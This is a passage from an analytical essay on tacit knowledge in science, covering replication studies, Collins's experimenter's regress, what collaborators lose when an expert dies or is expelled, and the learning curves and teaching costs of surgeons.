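The replicators then asked the original authors for help. Errington and colleagues rated the authors very or extremely helpful for 41 per cent of the experiments. Some sent raw data, cells and detailed instructions, and tracked down former colleagues. For another 32 per cent, the authors gave no help or did not reply. One author answered a question about method with "a standard procedure was used". The amount of help depended only slightly on how much the replicators had asked for, so workload doesn't explain most of the refusals. Even willing authors could be slow. The paperwork for one piece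 of DNA was still unfinished after more than a year, so the replicators made the DNA themselves.

Outside experts, often including one of the original authors, reviewed each protocol before the work began. The replicators started 76 experiments and had to change the procedure in 51 of them. They could make all the necessary changes in only 21 of those 51. They completed 50 experiments from 23 papers.

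*Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) reports that where the original paper had found a positive effect, the typical effect in the replication was 85 per cent smaller. Of these positive effects, 40 per cent replicated on at least three of five criteria.

Some replications may have failed because the replicators lacked skill. Commercial contract laboratories did many of the experiments, and BioPharm International reports that an editorial published with the first results acknowledged that they might have had too little expertise. Errington and colleagues found no consistent link between successful replication and the use of contract laboratories, the sharing of materials or the quality of the original authors' explanations. This is only weak evidence against the skill explanation, because there were few papers to compare and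 the experiments that needed the most skill may have been among those that nobody completed.

### The experimenter's regress

The dispute over the contract laboratories is hard to settle because people judge an experimenter's skill partly by the results. Collins described this problem, which he called the experimenter's regress, after studying physicists in the 1970s who were arguing about Joseph Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves. The physicists needed a good detector to find out whether detectable waves were reaching the Earth. But a good detector was one that gave the right answer, and they did not yet know whether the right answer was waves or no waves. Weber's supporters could always say that a critic who found nothing had built a bad detector.

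A little probability shows how much depends on this. Let p be the probability, before the replication, that an effect is real. Let s be the chance that this particular team would find the effect if it were real, and a the chance that the team would seem to find it if it were not. After a failure, the probability that the effect is real is

p (1 − s) / [p (1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − a)]

If p is one half and a is 5 per cent, a failure by a very competent team, with s at 90 per cent, lowers the probability that the effect is real from 50 to about 10 per cent. If the team is inexperienced and s is only 30 per cent, the probability falls only to about 42 per cent. Two scientists who disagree about s can therefore reasonably draw different conclusions, even if they agree about everything else in the experiment. The regress begins when the only way to estimate s is to see whether the team finds the effect.

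Collins and Evans, in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, hold that in new fields, scientists can choose between conflicting results only by judging the experimenters' competence. They say scientists decide at the same time which theory is right, which experiments to trust and who is skilled. The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin disagreed. He pointed out that Weber's critics had fed artificial pulses of energy into their detectors and picked them up better than Weber could. This showed, he argued, that their apparatus worked whether or not there were any gravitational waves. Collins replied that this test assumes gravitational waves act on a detector much as the pulses do.

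Collins is right that a calibration rests on an assumption, but scientists can often check that assumption separately, and they can learn something about s without being certain that the assumption holds. The laser builders faced no regress, because anyone could see whether a laser worked.

The cancer project used checks of this kind. In one experiment, the replicators had to get a gene working in at least 80 per cent of a batch of tumour cells before putting the cells into mice. They tried new cells, new DNA and the original authors' suggestions but never reached 80 per cent, so they stopped and recorded the original claim as untested. In another experiment, the tumours in the mice should have glowed but did not. The replicators selected brighter cells, ran a pilot study to find the right timing, and went on to test the drug. In both cases they could tell that the method was failing without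 looking at the result they were trying to replicate.

It also helps to have critics judge the method before anyone knows the outcome. Errington and colleagues found that reviewers who had approved a protocol often questioned it when the result disagreed with the original, and saw possible causes in differences that had seemed unimportant. Some of these objections may be correct, but each needs a new experiment to test it.

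### Tests of the skill explanation

Psychologists have run such experiments, and some supported the critics. In one classic study, people who held a pen between their teeth, which forces something like a smile, found cartoons funnier. Seventeen laboratories tried to repeat this, and none found a significant effect. Other researchers noticed that all seventeen had filmed the participants, which might make people self-conscious. The National Academies report that when these researchers randomly assigned people to be filmed or not, the effect appeared without the camera (p = 0.01) but not with it (p = 0.85).

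Those figures suggest that the camera made the difference, but one significant result and one non-significant result aren't enough to show it. A later study of nearly 3,900 people in 19 countries, the Many Smiles Collaboration (2022), found that imitating a smile made people feel somewhat happier. The evidence that holding a pen in the mouth has the same effect was still inconclusive.

A clearer example comes from eyewitness research, where 31 laboratories repeated a study on whether describing a face in words makes it harder to recognise later. Their first protocol accidentally changed the original procedure, and the effect was much larger once they corrected it. A written correction was enough, without anyone visiting the original laboratory.

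In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration published the results of an attempt to repeat 100 psychology studies, which led to the largest argument about skill. Only 36 per cent of the replications gave significant results, compared with 97 per cent of the originals. The replicators had rated in advance how much expertise each study would need. *A theory and methodology to quantify knowledge* (2019) shows that most replications of the studies rated as needing at least moderate expertise found effects close to zero, although the original effects were similar to those in the studies rated as needing less. We would expect this if the replicators lacked skill, but also if complicated studies gave the original researchers more chances to find a false effect.

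In 2016, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues noted that about 60 per cent of the replications succeeded when the original authors had endorsed the protocol, compared with about 15 per cent of the rest. They took this as a sign that many of the replications had been poor copies. But authors who doubted their own findings might have been less willing to endorse an attempt to repeat them.

*Many Labs 5* (2020), by Charles Ebersole and colleagues, tested the two readings against each other. The researchers chose ten of the 100 studies whose original authors had raised concerns about the replication design beforehand. Only one of the ten had replicated. They revised each protocol and put it through formal review by experts, then ran the old and new versions in several laboratories, with a median of about 1,280 participants per study. They measured each effect as a correlation, r, where 0 means no relationship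 and 1 a perfect one:

| Version of the study | Median effect (r) |
|---|---|
| Original studies | 0.37 |
| First replications | 0.11 |
| Same replication protocols, run again in more laboratories | 0.04 |
| Protocols revised after expert review | 0.05 |

Expert review of the protocols made almost no difference to the results. If bad protocols had caused the failures, the revised versions should have produced results much closer to 0.37. Ten disputed studies cannot represent all of psychology, but they were the ones for which the skill explanation had looked most promising.

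*Many Labs 4* (2022), by Richard Klein and colleagues, directly varied the original authors' involvement in replications of a well-known finding from terror management theory, which holds that thinking about death makes people defend their own culture more strongly. In the original study, Americans who had written about their own death more strongly preferred the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of an anti-American one. Some laboratories used a protocol designed with advice from the original authors, while others designed their own without expert help. Across 17 laboratories and 1,550 participants, neither version produced the effect.

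Supporters of the theory objected to an earlier version of this analysis. Armand Chatard and colleagues (2020) noted that it included laboratories with fewer participants than the researchers' plan required. When they left those laboratories out, they found the effect in the laboratories that the original authors had advised. The published version excludes the small laboratories and still shows no effect. Julia Haaf and colleagues (2020) repeated the analysis under many rules for choosing participants and laboratories, and found that most versions gave evidence against the effect.

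Klein and colleagues concluded that their study could not show whether expert advice helps, because they found no effect for the advice to strengthen. That is true of advice in general, but the result is still informative about this particular finding. Either the original was a false positive, or it depended on conditions that even the original researchers could not identify, or those conditions no longer exist. The last is a real possibility, since attitudes to death and to America can change in twenty years.

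Someone who agrees with Collins could make a different objection to both projects. Their experts gave written advice and comments on a protocol, whereas Checkhov had to be in the Glasgow laboratory in person. If psychologists have a tacit skill in handling participants, reviewing a document may not pass it on. In a fairer test, the original experimenters would run half of the sessions themselves. But anyone who makes this objection has to say what the skill is. Aligning a clamp is an obvious candidate for something people must be shown, but it is harder to see what hidden skill goes into giving a student a questionnaire. Anyone who believes there is one should be able to demonstrate it by producing the effect in front of sceptics.

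### Replicators at work

Later large replication projects have also had mixed results. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative (2025) organised 56 laboratories to repeat a random sample of the country's biomedical experiments. An independent committee judged which replications were good enough to count, and accepted 97, covering 47 experiments. Between 15 and 45 per cent of the experiments replicated, depending on the criterion. Because the committee excluded some badly done replications, it is harder to blame all the remaining failures on the replicators.

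*Testing the reproducibility of ecological studies on insect behavior* (2025) reports on the same experiments, run by three laboratories on three kinds of insect. The laboratories reproduced the original direction and significance of the effects in 83 per cent of cases, but the size of the effect in only 66 per cent. For sawflies and flour beetles, the effect of the treatment differed between laboratories even though they had harmonised their protocols. One possible reason is that strict control makes a laboratory's results more specific to its own conditions. A result that appears only at one temperature and with one batch of food may be correct and still fail to replicate under other conditions. In drug experiments on mice, however, harmonising the protocols did bring the laboratories' results closer together.

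Many researchers still find that written protocols are not enough. In *What helps and hinders reproducible research?* (2026), an engineer said that handling one material, including how hard to pull it and when to let go, was "just down to experience". Even the standard procedure for extracting DNA from bacteria, which students learn as an exercise, varies from person to person. *Practicing virology* (2022), an account of repeating a classic experiment on a plant virus, notes that people usually learn the technique behind such protocols by apprenticeship.

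Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2026), in *Replication after Collins*, returned to Collins's method and observed psychologists as they repeated experiments. They found many kinds of tacit knowledge, including skill, experience, judgement and feeling. The psychologists also had to negotiate over what counted as the same experiment and the same result, much as Collins's physicists had. Brenninkmeijer and colleagues suggest that replicators become ethnographers of their own science, because copying someone else's study forces them to think about practices they would otherwise take for granted. Replication may therefore be a good way to record unwritten methods, even when the result does not hold up. It is also a lot of work, and the psychologists sometimes reflected on whether it was worth the effort.

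## What science loses when an expert dies or is expelled

When a replication fails, it is hard to tell whether the original scientists had a skill they never wrote down. Economists have tried another way to measure how much expertise one person carries, by studying what happens to other people's work after a scientist suddenly dies or has to leave. The scientist's papers are still available, so if colleagues do worse for years afterwards, they must have depended on something the papers did not supply.

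The departure has to be unexpected. Scientists often stop working together because a line of research has run dry, and their output might then have fallen anyway. A sudden death has little to do with how well the survivors' work was going, so it comes close to an experiment that nobody could ethically run. Researchers also need to know how the survivors would otherwise have done, since scientists publish more at some ages than at others. They therefore compare the survivors with similar people who lost nobody. If A is the average output of the survivors and B that of the comparison group, the estimated effect is

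(A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

This is correct if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the death.

Such an estimate measures tacit knowledge together with the grants, introductions and new ideas that the expert would have supplied in later years. It leaves out whatever the expert had already taught, because the survivors keep that. It applies only where the field carries on, not where everyone stops practising a skill at once.

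### The deaths of 112 eminent scientists

In *Superstar Extinction* (2008), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang started with 10,349 elite American life scientists, about 5 per cent of the profession, chosen for their grants, citations, patents and honours. They identified those who died between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. They then used obituaries, which usually gave the cause of death, to exclude 136 scientists whose colleagues could have expected the death. The remaining 112 died at an average age of 57.

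These stars had written papers with 5,267 other members of American medical faculties. The researchers matched nearly all of these coauthors with coauthors of stars who had not died. Each pair had careers of similar length, similar output before the star's death and a similar history of working with their respective stars. The researchers then counted everyone's papers each year, giving more weight to papers in journals whose articles attract more citations.

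After a star died, the coauthors' weighted output fell by about 8 per cent. Some of this was the loss of papers they would have written with the star, but their output with other people also fell by about 5 per cent. The loss built up over three or four years and showed no sign of recovery, so grief is an unlikely explanation. Assigning invented dates of death to the comparison group produced no effect.

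Each star had 47 such coauthors on average, so with a fall of 5 to 8 per cent, together they lost about as much every year as two to four of them would normally have produced. Most of them were not working with the star at the time. The typical coauthor had written only one paper with the star, and on average the last joint paper was nine years old.

To find out what the stars had been supplying, Azoulay and colleagues checked which coauthors lost the most:

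| What the star may have supplied | Who should then lose most | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Skills needed in joint projects | Close and recent coauthors | No significant extra loss |
| Influence over grants | Coauthors of stars with ties to grant review panels | No extra loss |
| Introductions to other scientists | Coauthors of the best-connected stars | No significant extra loss |
| Continued help for former trainees | Former trainees | No extra loss |
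| Help within the institution | Coauthors at the same institution | No extra loss |
| Ideas | Coauthors working on similar topics | Larger loss |
| Ideas of high quality | Coauthors of the most cited stars | Larger loss, of borderline significance |

The researchers measured how similar a coauthor's topics were to the star's by comparing the keywords on papers the two had written separately. By their estimates, the quarter of coauthors with the most overlap lost about 17 per cent of their output, and the rest about 6 per cent. (The paper's text gives 12.2 per cent, but that is roughly the difference between the two groups.) Coauthors whose names had only appeared in the middle of the author list, where the least involved contributors usually go, seem to have lost no output. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the stars had mainly been a source of ideas for an "invisible college" of people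 working on the same problems.

The evidence that coauthors lost ideas rather than skill is weaker than it looks in the table. With only 112 deaths, many of the estimates are imprecise. For coauthors who had written ten or more papers with the star, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from an extra loss of about 15 per cent to an advantage of about 11 per cent. An extra loss as large as the one for coauthors who worked on similar topics falls well within that range. Close coauthors may well have lost a skill they could not replace, and the study would not have detected it.

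### Professors dismissed in Nazi Germany

Azoulay and colleagues studied established scientists, many of whom ran their own laboratories. They had no data on students and postdoctoral researchers, who probably had the most to learn. The best evidence on students comes from Germany. On 7 April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most professors. By the end of 1934, German universities had lost 41 of their 224 mathematics professors. These 41 had written nearly half of the professors' recent work, with papers weighted by later citations.

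Göttingen lost ten of its 17 mathematicians to the dismissals and Berlin lost five of 13, while more than a dozen departments lost nobody. When the Nazi minister of education asked David Hilbert, one of the leading mathematicians of the time, at a banquet in 1934 how mathematics was doing in Göttingen, Hilbert replied, "There is really none any more."

*Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) followed the 690 people who earned a doctorate in mathematics at a German university between 1923 and 1938. Good students tend to choose good departments, so their later success does not prove that the teaching was good. Waldinger therefore used only the changes in quality caused by the dismissals. He measured a department's quality by how often other mathematicians cited its professors' papers, and allowed for changes in the number of students per professor. Most of the dismissed professors left the country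 immediately, so they could hardly go on supervising, and the universities took years to fill most of the vacancies.

The table shows the effect of a fall in quality of one standard deviation, a common measure of how much departments differ:

| Outcome for the student | All students | Effect of the fall in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | 13 percentage points lower |
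| Became a full professor | 19% | 10 percentage points lower |
| Had any later citations | 30% | 16 percentage points lower |
| Average lifetime citations | 11 | 6.3 fewer |

These effects are large, and some lasted for the student's whole career. Inside Higher Ed reports that the students who suffered most had been working with highly cited professors.

In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), Waldinger studied physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts, covering all German universities. He found that losing colleagues from their own department did not reduce their output, even when the colleagues were outstanding, but losing good coauthors did, wherever the coauthors had worked. So a trained scientist seems to gain little from having an expert in the same department unless the two work together.

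Waldinger attributes the contrast to professional networks: young researchers do not yet have contacts outside their own university, so they depend on colleagues there. The results would look the same if the students suffered from losing teaching, because they still had to learn how to choose a problem and how to tell a promising proof from a hopeless one, while professors had already learned what they needed from others. Some students also lost a supervisor halfway through a thesis, which would be disruptive even if the next supervisor were just as good.

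*Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the effects of the dismissals with those of the Allied bombing of universities during the Second World War. Losing 10 per cent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and output stayed lower in the long run. Losing 10 per cent of its buildings and equipment lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and output later recovered. This is consistent with the finding about colleagues, because a department loses a dismissed scientist's own papers even if everyone else works as well as before.

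Laboratories can buy standard equipment on the open market, as Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) point out in *The returns to physical capital*, but a leading mathematician is harder to replace. Ganguli and Waldinger (2023) apply the same reasoning in *War and Science in Ukraine*. They find that the loss of scientists explains most of the fall in Ukrainian research since the war began, and recommend that reconstruction concentrate on helping scientists stay in research and return to the country.

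### Inventors who lose a partner

Stars are unusual, so we may learn little about ordinary experts from their deaths. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, linked American patents to tax records and found 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger. They matched each one to a living inventor born in the same year who had applied for the same number of patents. Then they compared the dead inventors' co-inventors, about 14,000 people, with those of the living inventors.

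Eight years after the death, the surviving partners were earning 4 per cent less than they otherwise would have, or about $7,000 a year. Their citation-weighted patents were also 15 per cent lower. Waldinger had found similar losses among German scientists. When a coauthor of average quality was dismissed, their publications fell by 13 per cent in physics and 16.5 per cent in chemistry.

Inventors who had worked for the same employer as the dead person, but had never shared a patent with them, lost nothing, and their patenting rose slightly. There was also no measurable effect on the co-inventors of the dead person's co-inventors. As in Germany, only people who had worked directly with the lost colleague suffered.

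Most of the loss was in joint work. Survivors' patents fell by about 9 per cent on average, but by only about 3 per cent if we leave out those they shared with the dead inventor. Inventors therefore seem to learn something from their partners that they can use in other work. But survivors lose much more because they can no longer invent with the partner who died, and they do not fully make up for it with new partners.

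A partner may be hard to replace because two people gradually learn to work with each other, or because good partners are rare. Jaravel and colleagues found that the first explanation fits better. The loss grew steadily with the time since the pair's first joint patent, and each extra year added about a quarter of the average loss. They do not claim that this comparison proves cause and effect, since pairs who met long ago may differ in other ways. If the problem were that good partners are rare, survivors should recover sooner where there are many inventors in the same specialty nearby. Survivors in such places did find new partners faster, but they lost just as much.

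If they are right, some expertise belongs to a partnership, and neither partner could have passed it on alone. A newcomer with all of the dead inventor's technical knowledge would still need years to build the rest with the survivor. This kind of expertise has no obvious place among Collins's five kinds of knowledge, because each describes something that one person has and another lacks.

### Outsiders enter the field

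The death of a leading scientist may hurt their coauthors' work without setting back science as a whole. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied the fields in which eminent life scientists were working when they died early. The stars' collaborators published less in these fields afterwards, but people who had never worked with the stars published noticeably more. The working-paper version, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, covers 452 deaths and reports that this increase averaged 8.6 per cent.

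The newcomers built on different earlier research, and an unusually large share of their papers became highly cited. The 2019 paper suggests that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a field's leader while the leader is alive. The physicist Max Planck made a similar point, usually paraphrased as "science advances one funeral at a time."

This is strong evidence against using the coauthors' decline to measure what science loses when an expert dies. The newcomers seem to have managed without the star's knowledge, rather than recovering it, by asking other questions or using other methods. The field could have done better even if the star's skill vanished completely, just as physicists could stop worrying about Checkhov's pig fat once they had a better way to support a crystal.

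### Knowledge, money, contacts and reputation

The newcomers' success also raises doubt about what the coauthors lost. The main evidence that the stars supplied ideas is that output fell most among coauthors who worked on similar topics. But those coauthors would also have gained the most from a powerful friend in their field. A star may review their papers, recommend them to editors and discourage rivals. If the star's death let outsiders in, the coauthors would have faced more competition for the same journals and grants, and their output could have fallen without any loss of knowledge. Azoulay and colleagues (2008) tested for influence over grants but accept that they could not rule out influence over journals.

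The German students present the same difficulty. A famous supervisor teaches a student how to do mathematics, but also writes the letter that gets the student a job. The job gives the student time to write papers that others will cite, so even lifetime citations partly reflect contacts.

Some researchers have tried to separate these causes more finely. Alexander Oettl identified helpful immunologists by how often other scientists thanked them in print. *Knowledge Transmission Across Ages* (2024), another study of collaborators' deaths, uses the age of the work cited in a dead inventor's patents to judge whether the survivors had lost up-to-date knowledge or a relationship in which both sides had invested.

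Such measures help, but all these studies count papers, patents, citations, careers or earnings, and none tests whether the survivors can still do something they could do before. Scientists who lose a grant will publish less even if their skill is undiminished, and those who lose access to a vital technique may publish just as much by changing topic. To isolate tacit knowledge, someone would have to follow a particular technique and check whether the survivors can still make it work, as Collins did with the laser.

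## Training a surgeon

To tell whether a physicist had learned to build a laser, Collins could check whether it produced a beam. Surgery allows a similar test on thousands of cases, because hospitals record who did each operation and how the patient fared. Researchers can follow surgeons' results from their first operations to their thousandth. They can also calculate what the teaching costs, since much of it happens in an operating theatre, where time is expensive.

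Most of the evidence comes from American teaching hospitals. Doctors there who train as surgeons spend about five years as residents, operating under a qualified surgeon called the attending. Some then take a fellowship, which is further training in a narrower specialty.

### The first 250 operations

Surgeons often remove the whole prostate to treat cancer that has not visibly spread. Prostate cells make a protein called PSA. Once the gland is gone, the blood should contain almost no PSA, so a later rise usually means that some cancer survived. Vickers, Bianco and colleagues (2007), in *The surgical learning curve for prostate cancer control after radical prostatectomy*, used PSA tests to draw a learning curve, which plots how well people do a task against how often they have done it. They studied 7,765 men on whom 72 surgeons performed open surgery at four American academic hospitals between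 1987 and 2003.

A patient's risk of recurrence within five years was 17.9 per cent if the surgeon had done ten of these operations before, and 10.7 per cent if the surgeon had done 250. That is one extra recurrence for every 14 patients treated by the less experienced surgeons. The risk did not start to level off until about a surgeon's 250th operation.

This comparison would be misleading if beginners operated on sicker men. The researchers allowed for that with a statistical model, which Bianco, Vickers and colleagues (2010), in *Variations among experienced surgeons in cancer control after open radical prostatectomy*, describe in more detail. In a model of this type, the chance that a patient is still free of recurrence after t years is

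1 / [1 + (λt)ᵏ]

where k sets the shape of the curve. The value of λ depends on the patient's PSA before surgery, how abnormal the cancer cells looked, how far the tumour had grown, the year of the operation and the surgeon's experience. A higher λ means earlier recurrences. To isolate the effect of experience, the researchers kept everything else at the same typical values and changed only the number of earlier operations.

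They included the year because PSA testing spread during the study, so doctors were finding cancers earlier just as the surgeons were gaining experience. The result was the same when they used only patients from after 1995. They also worried that weak surgeons might fail to attract patients and give up, which would place them only at the start of the curve and make beginners look worse than they were. To check this, the team repeated the analysis with only surgeons who had done at least 100 operations, as Vickers and Cronin (2010) explain in *Data and programming code from the studies on the learning curve*. The finding held up in this check too.

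The count starts with the first operation after residency, or after fellowship for surgeons who did one, so even the beginners on this curve were fully qualified to operate alone. They still needed about 250 more patients to match an experienced surgeon's results.

Few surgeons remove 250 prostates. Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Prostate Cancer Surgery Often Performed by Surgeons with Little Experience* reports that about 80 per cent of the American surgeons who treated prostate cancer in 2005 removed fewer than ten prostates that year, and more than a quarter removed only one. At nine a year, a surgeon needs almost 28 years to reach 250, even if no skill fades between operations. Vickers and his colleagues concluded that most surgeons would not reach 250 in their careers. Only 2 per cent did 50 or more a year, enough to reach 250 in five years.

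If the risk of recurrence fell in a straight line from 17.9 to 10.7 per cent as a surgeon learned, the average patient during that period would run an extra risk of 3.6 percentage points. Over 250 patients, that makes about nine more recurrences than if an experienced surgeon had operated on all of them. The real curve falls fastest at the start, so the true number is probably lower.

Equally experienced surgeons can still get different results. After allowing for experience and for differences between patients, Bianco and colleagues found seven surgeons with recurrence rates below 10 per cent and five with rates above 25 per cent. This variation was not statistically significant among patients treated after 1995, but there were so few of them that the test would have missed a real difference about half the time. Vickers and Cronin add that surgeons without fellowship training started with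 much the same recurrence rates as those who had it, but then did not improve. Perhaps a fellowship teaches surgeons how to learn from their own cases, or perhaps the surgeons who seek one are more determined to improve.

### Starting again with a new technique

In the late 1990s, surgeons began to remove the prostate by keyhole surgery, passing a camera and long instruments through small cuts. *The surgical learning curve for laparoscopic compared to open radical prostatectomy* (Vickers, Savage and colleagues, 2009) analysed 4,702 of these operations by 29 surgeons in Europe and North America. The data included the first patient of the surgeon who originated the technique.

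The five-year risk of recurrence was 17 per cent when the surgeon had done ten earlier keyhole operations, 16 per cent after 250 and 9 per cent after 750. Surgeons improved more slowly than with open surgery. One likely reason is that they have to work from a flat picture, with instruments that dull their sense of touch. Only five of the surgeons had done 250 or more operations, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain, and Vickers and colleagues warn against concluding that surgeons learn almost nothing from the first 250.

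Sixteen of the 29 surgeons had already removed prostates by open surgery. They did much worse at keyhole surgery than the other 13, even though they already knew the disease, the organ and the purpose of every step. For a typical patient whose surgeon had done 100 keyhole operations, the risk of recurrence was 20.1 per cent if the surgeon had previously operated by the open method and 7.8 per cent if not. The patients of the former open surgeons had, if anything, slightly milder cancers.

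Vickers and colleagues suggest that the anatomy looks subtly different through the camera, and that surgeons who know the open view may try to fit what they see into the wrong mental picture. If so, some of their old skill was a handicap. I don't put much weight on the size of the gap, because equally experienced surgeons can differ by just as much, and a few poor ones among the sixteen could account for some of it. But the study doesn't support the idea that surgeons who have mastered an operation keep that mastery when they switch to a new technique.

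To see whether having a teacher helped, the researchers also compared the surgeons who first developed the keyhole operation with those who could learn it from someone else. They found no significant difference in recurrence after allowing for experience, but with 29 surgeons they could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

*Laparoscopic radical prostatectomy*, by Brown, describes a urologist who took a six-month fellowship before introducing the operation in a less busy practice. He had taken part in 52 operations and performed all or part of 28. In the new practice, 47 per cent of patients had cancer cells at the edge of the removed tissue, a sign that the surgeon may have left some cancer behind. In the larger keyhole study, the figure was 24 per cent for surgeons with fewer than 50 operations. Brown concluded that the fellowship had not removed the learning curve.

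### What surgeons leave out

Teaching cannot replace more of this practice, perhaps partly because surgeons leave out so much when they explain an operation. In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) filmed three surgeons at the University of Southern California as they taught residents to do a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. All three were known in their department as outstanding teachers. The researchers told them to think aloud and to describe every step and decision as thoroughly as they could. Afterwards, the surgeons described the procedure again and could add whatever they had missed.

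Then came the cognitive task analysis, a set of structured interviews designed to draw out what experts decide and how. An interviewer who had reviewed the films asked each surgeon probing questions about the decisions behind the visible movements and about the hardest parts of the task. From the answers, the researchers drew up a list of 26 essential steps and another of decisions, such as how hard the doctor can push without causing harm. They checked both lists against what the surgeons had told the residents:

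| Surgeon | Steps mentioned | Steps explained well enough to show how | Decisions described |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

Sullivan and colleagues think the surgeons left out steps because years of practice had made those steps automatic, so the surgeons no longer noticed taking them. The surgeons weren't keeping secrets, and they had no reason to simplify for beginners because the researchers had asked for every detail. They could describe many of the missing steps when asked the right question. In Collins's terms, most of what they left out was closer to mismatched salience than to knowledge that nobody can put into words.

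*The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012) found that surgeons who described a procedure without help omitted nearly 70 per cent of the decision steps. A structured interview with one surgeon produced a fuller account than several surgeons gave unaided.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports a similar test with an emergency operation to open a patient's airway through the neck. When three experts taught the operation, they omitted 73 per cent of the decisions and explained how to perform only 13 per cent of the actions. In interviews, they covered 44 per cent of all the steps unprompted and 66 per cent with prompting, so each expert still left out about a third.

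These percentages come from very few people. The colonoscopy and airway studies each tested three experts, and the airway list contained only five decisions, so 73 per cent means that the average expert omitted between three and four of them. The colonoscopy study used one interviewer and drew its lists from the same three surgeons, with no independent standard. The airway study was better in this respect, because three other surgeons helped establish the complete list.

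Both studies also compared the lists with transcripts of what the surgeons said. A resident at the table could see some of the steps that nobody explained, and showing is a good way to teach those. But a resident can't see the surgeon's decisions, especially decisions to leave something alone.

Sullivan and colleagues estimate that the colonoscopy analysis took about 30 hours. That is a short time to spend on a document that every later resident can read before going into theatre. They mention two randomised studies in which surgical trainees learned more from teaching based on cognitive task analysis. In *Cognitive task analysis for expert-based instruction in healthcare*, Clark puts the average gain in learning at 45 per cent over instruction based on ordinary task analysis. Clark helped to write the studies of what surgeons omit, so it would be useful for researchers with less of a stake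 in the method to confirm the figure.

For this part of surgery, the economists who say knowledge goes unwritten because of the cost of writing it down seem to be half right. The thirty hours were always affordable, but the surgeons could not have written the document alone for any amount of money, because they didn't know what they were leaving out.

A complete list would also be hard to use. *Dissecting cardiac surgery* reports 137 items drawn from interviews with nine experts on heart-bypass operations, including 33 decision points, 43 pitfalls and 38 strategies. A resident who memorised them all would be like Ryle's weak chess player, and would still need to recognise a pitfall in time to avoid it.

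### The price of a slower operation

Most teaching still takes place during operations, and it slows them down. Bridges and Diamond (1999), in *The financial impact of teaching surgical residents in the operating room*, found no earlier published figures for what this costs. At their hospital in Knoxville, Tennessee, the same attendings operated sometimes with residents and sometimes without, so Bridges and Diamond could compare the two across 14,452 operations of 62 types. Operations took longer with residents for 46 of the types and less time for the other 16.

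Between July 1993 and March 1997, the net total was 2,050 extra hours, or about 186 for each of the 11 residents who finished their training in that period. Bridges and Diamond put the cost at $47,970 per graduate, or roughly $257 an hour in the prices of the time. They estimated the national cost at $53 million a year for 1,014 graduates, though multiplying their figures gives just under $49 million.

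More recent studies disagree about how much time residents add. Ahmad, Driscoll and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Opportunity Cost of Resident Involvement*, examined hip and knee replacements at one academic hospital. Mzeihem, Karam and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing resident participation and its effect on postoperative complications*, used a US national database to study repairs of broken hips. Dones, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Resident Involvement on Surgery for Pelvic Organ Prolapse*, followed one surgeon who worked with residents at one hospital and with an experienced physician assistant at another. *The impact of resident involvement and postgraduate year* covers surgery for sleep apnoea, and *Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery in Resident Training* covers keyhole operations on the bowel.

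| Operation | Study | Minutes added with residents |
|---|---|---|
| Hip replacement | Ahmad and colleagues | 4 |
| Knee replacement | Ahmad and colleagues | 8 |
| Repair of a broken hip | Mzeihem and colleagues | 17 |
| Sleep apnoea surgery | *The impact of resident involvement and postgraduate year* | 37 with senior residents, 40 with juniors |
| Repair of a prolapse | Dones and colleagues | 49 |
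| Keyhole bowel surgery | *Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery in Resident Training* | 50 |

The results differ partly because the studies compared different things. In the prolapse study, residents new to the specialty replaced an assistant with more than 15 years' experience, so the surgeon had to teach while working without a skilled helper. Patients with broken hips waited ten minutes longer between the start of anaesthesia and the first cut when a resident took part. Surgical teaching is unlikely to explain all of that delay, so teaching hospitals may work more slowly in general.

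The delay also depends on how much the resident already knows. In the joint-replacement study, junior residents caused most of it. Senior residents were about as efficient as an attending working alone, and a hip replacement with a senior resident took less total time in theatre, saving about $13. Residents also shortened the set-up by nearly two minutes. Advanced learners may therefore make up for some of the time they took up as beginners. In the sleep apnoea study, however, senior residents were hardly any faster than juniors.

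Ahmad and colleagues give enough detail to work out a cost per trainee. They price the extra operating time at $36.81 for a hip and $76.51 for a knee. Suppose that a resident takes part in 100 of each during training, a number I have chosen only for the example. The extra time is then

100 × 4.0 + 100 × 7.9 = 1,190 minutes

or just under 20 hours, and the cost is

100 × $36.81 + 100 × $76.51 = $11,332

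The faster set-up reduces this, so a hip operation costs only $15.16 extra when all the time in theatre is counted. (The matching figure for a knee, $7.22 for 6.3 minutes, looks like a mistake, since at the price per minute for hips it would be about $41.) These amounts are small for a hospital, but they cover two routine operations, and a surgeon has to learn many others.

It is less clear whether teaching harms patients. Mzeihem and colleagues found complications in 45 per cent of the patients whose operations involved residents and 33 per cent of the others. Blood transfusions accounted for much of the difference, and serious complications were about equally common in both groups, at just over 10 per cent. *Association Between Resident Participation in Cesarean Delivery and Complications and Operative Times* (Mims, Allshouse and Metz, 2026) covers 28,087 caesareans. Serious harm to the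 mother was not significantly more common when a resident took part, but the estimate was imprecise, and the data were compatible with anything from a 29 per cent lower risk to more than twice the risk.

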